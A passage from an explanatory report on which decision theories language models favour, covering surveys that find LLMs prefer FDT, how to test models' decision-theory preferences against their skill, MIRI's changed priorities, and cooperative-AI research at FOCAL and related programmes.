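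Training text is another likely influence. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal survey, found that the major language models take one box in Newcomb's problem but smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which is the combination that FDT recommends. Its possible explanations include that human raters reward answers that sound thoughtful and cooperative, and that these answers are simply correct. In the Kimi researchers' comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 samples. FDT is much less popular among academic philosophers than on internet forums, which suggests that the models' preference comes partly from their training text.

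Tests of a model's decision theory need to separate its preferences from its skill. The question set that Kundu and colleagues used includes questions about preferences, such as whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself. It also includes questions that test skill, such as whether someone should buy and wear a sleep mask before facing the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the model has to work out the effect of not seeing the boxes. Two models can agree on many such questions because they are equally skilled, and even random answers would match about 34% of the time.

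### The research in 2025 and 2026

MIRI, which did much to start this line of research, now has other priorities. In December 2024 a member of its communications team told a forum user that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* lists alignment papers among its past achievements, and governance research and a book among its recent ones. By March 2026, according to a copy of its research page saved by Longterm Wiki, MIRI was concentrating on persuading policymakers to halt the development of increasingly general AI. MIRI may still consider the theory important, since expecting powerful AI to arrive before the theory was ready would also be a reason to change course.

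Some of its former researchers have tried to continue their work independently. According to a comment under *MIRI's June 2024 newsletter* (2024), a network called AFFINE applied for funding for several of them but received relatively little. The commenter complained that the field still had no institution to support it.

Work on cooperation between AI systems has found more support. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 to establish the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. The lab's founder, Vincent Conitzer, says in the talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that it is especially interested in "tragedies of algorithmic interaction", in which AI systems that each pursue their own goals produce a result that is bad for all of them. In a research agenda with the same title, Conitzer and Oesterheld propose a game theory for highly advanced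 AI agents, which differ in some ways from the players game theorists usually study. The lab's approach doesn't require settling which decision theory is correct, because it can also change the conditions under which agents meet.

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a programme for testing such changes on language models. The programme began with CoopEval, a 2026 framework for comparing mechanisms meant to sustain cooperation, and includes the experiments on similarity scores. More theoretical work also continues, including work by Cooper and colleagues on causal agents and by Aryal and colleagues on infra-Bayesian agents.

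The Kimi researchers propose a contest as the next step. One team would look for realistic training that makes a model favour CDT, and another would try to prevent the effect. Nobody yet has a good estimate of how large the effect is in the training of commercial models.
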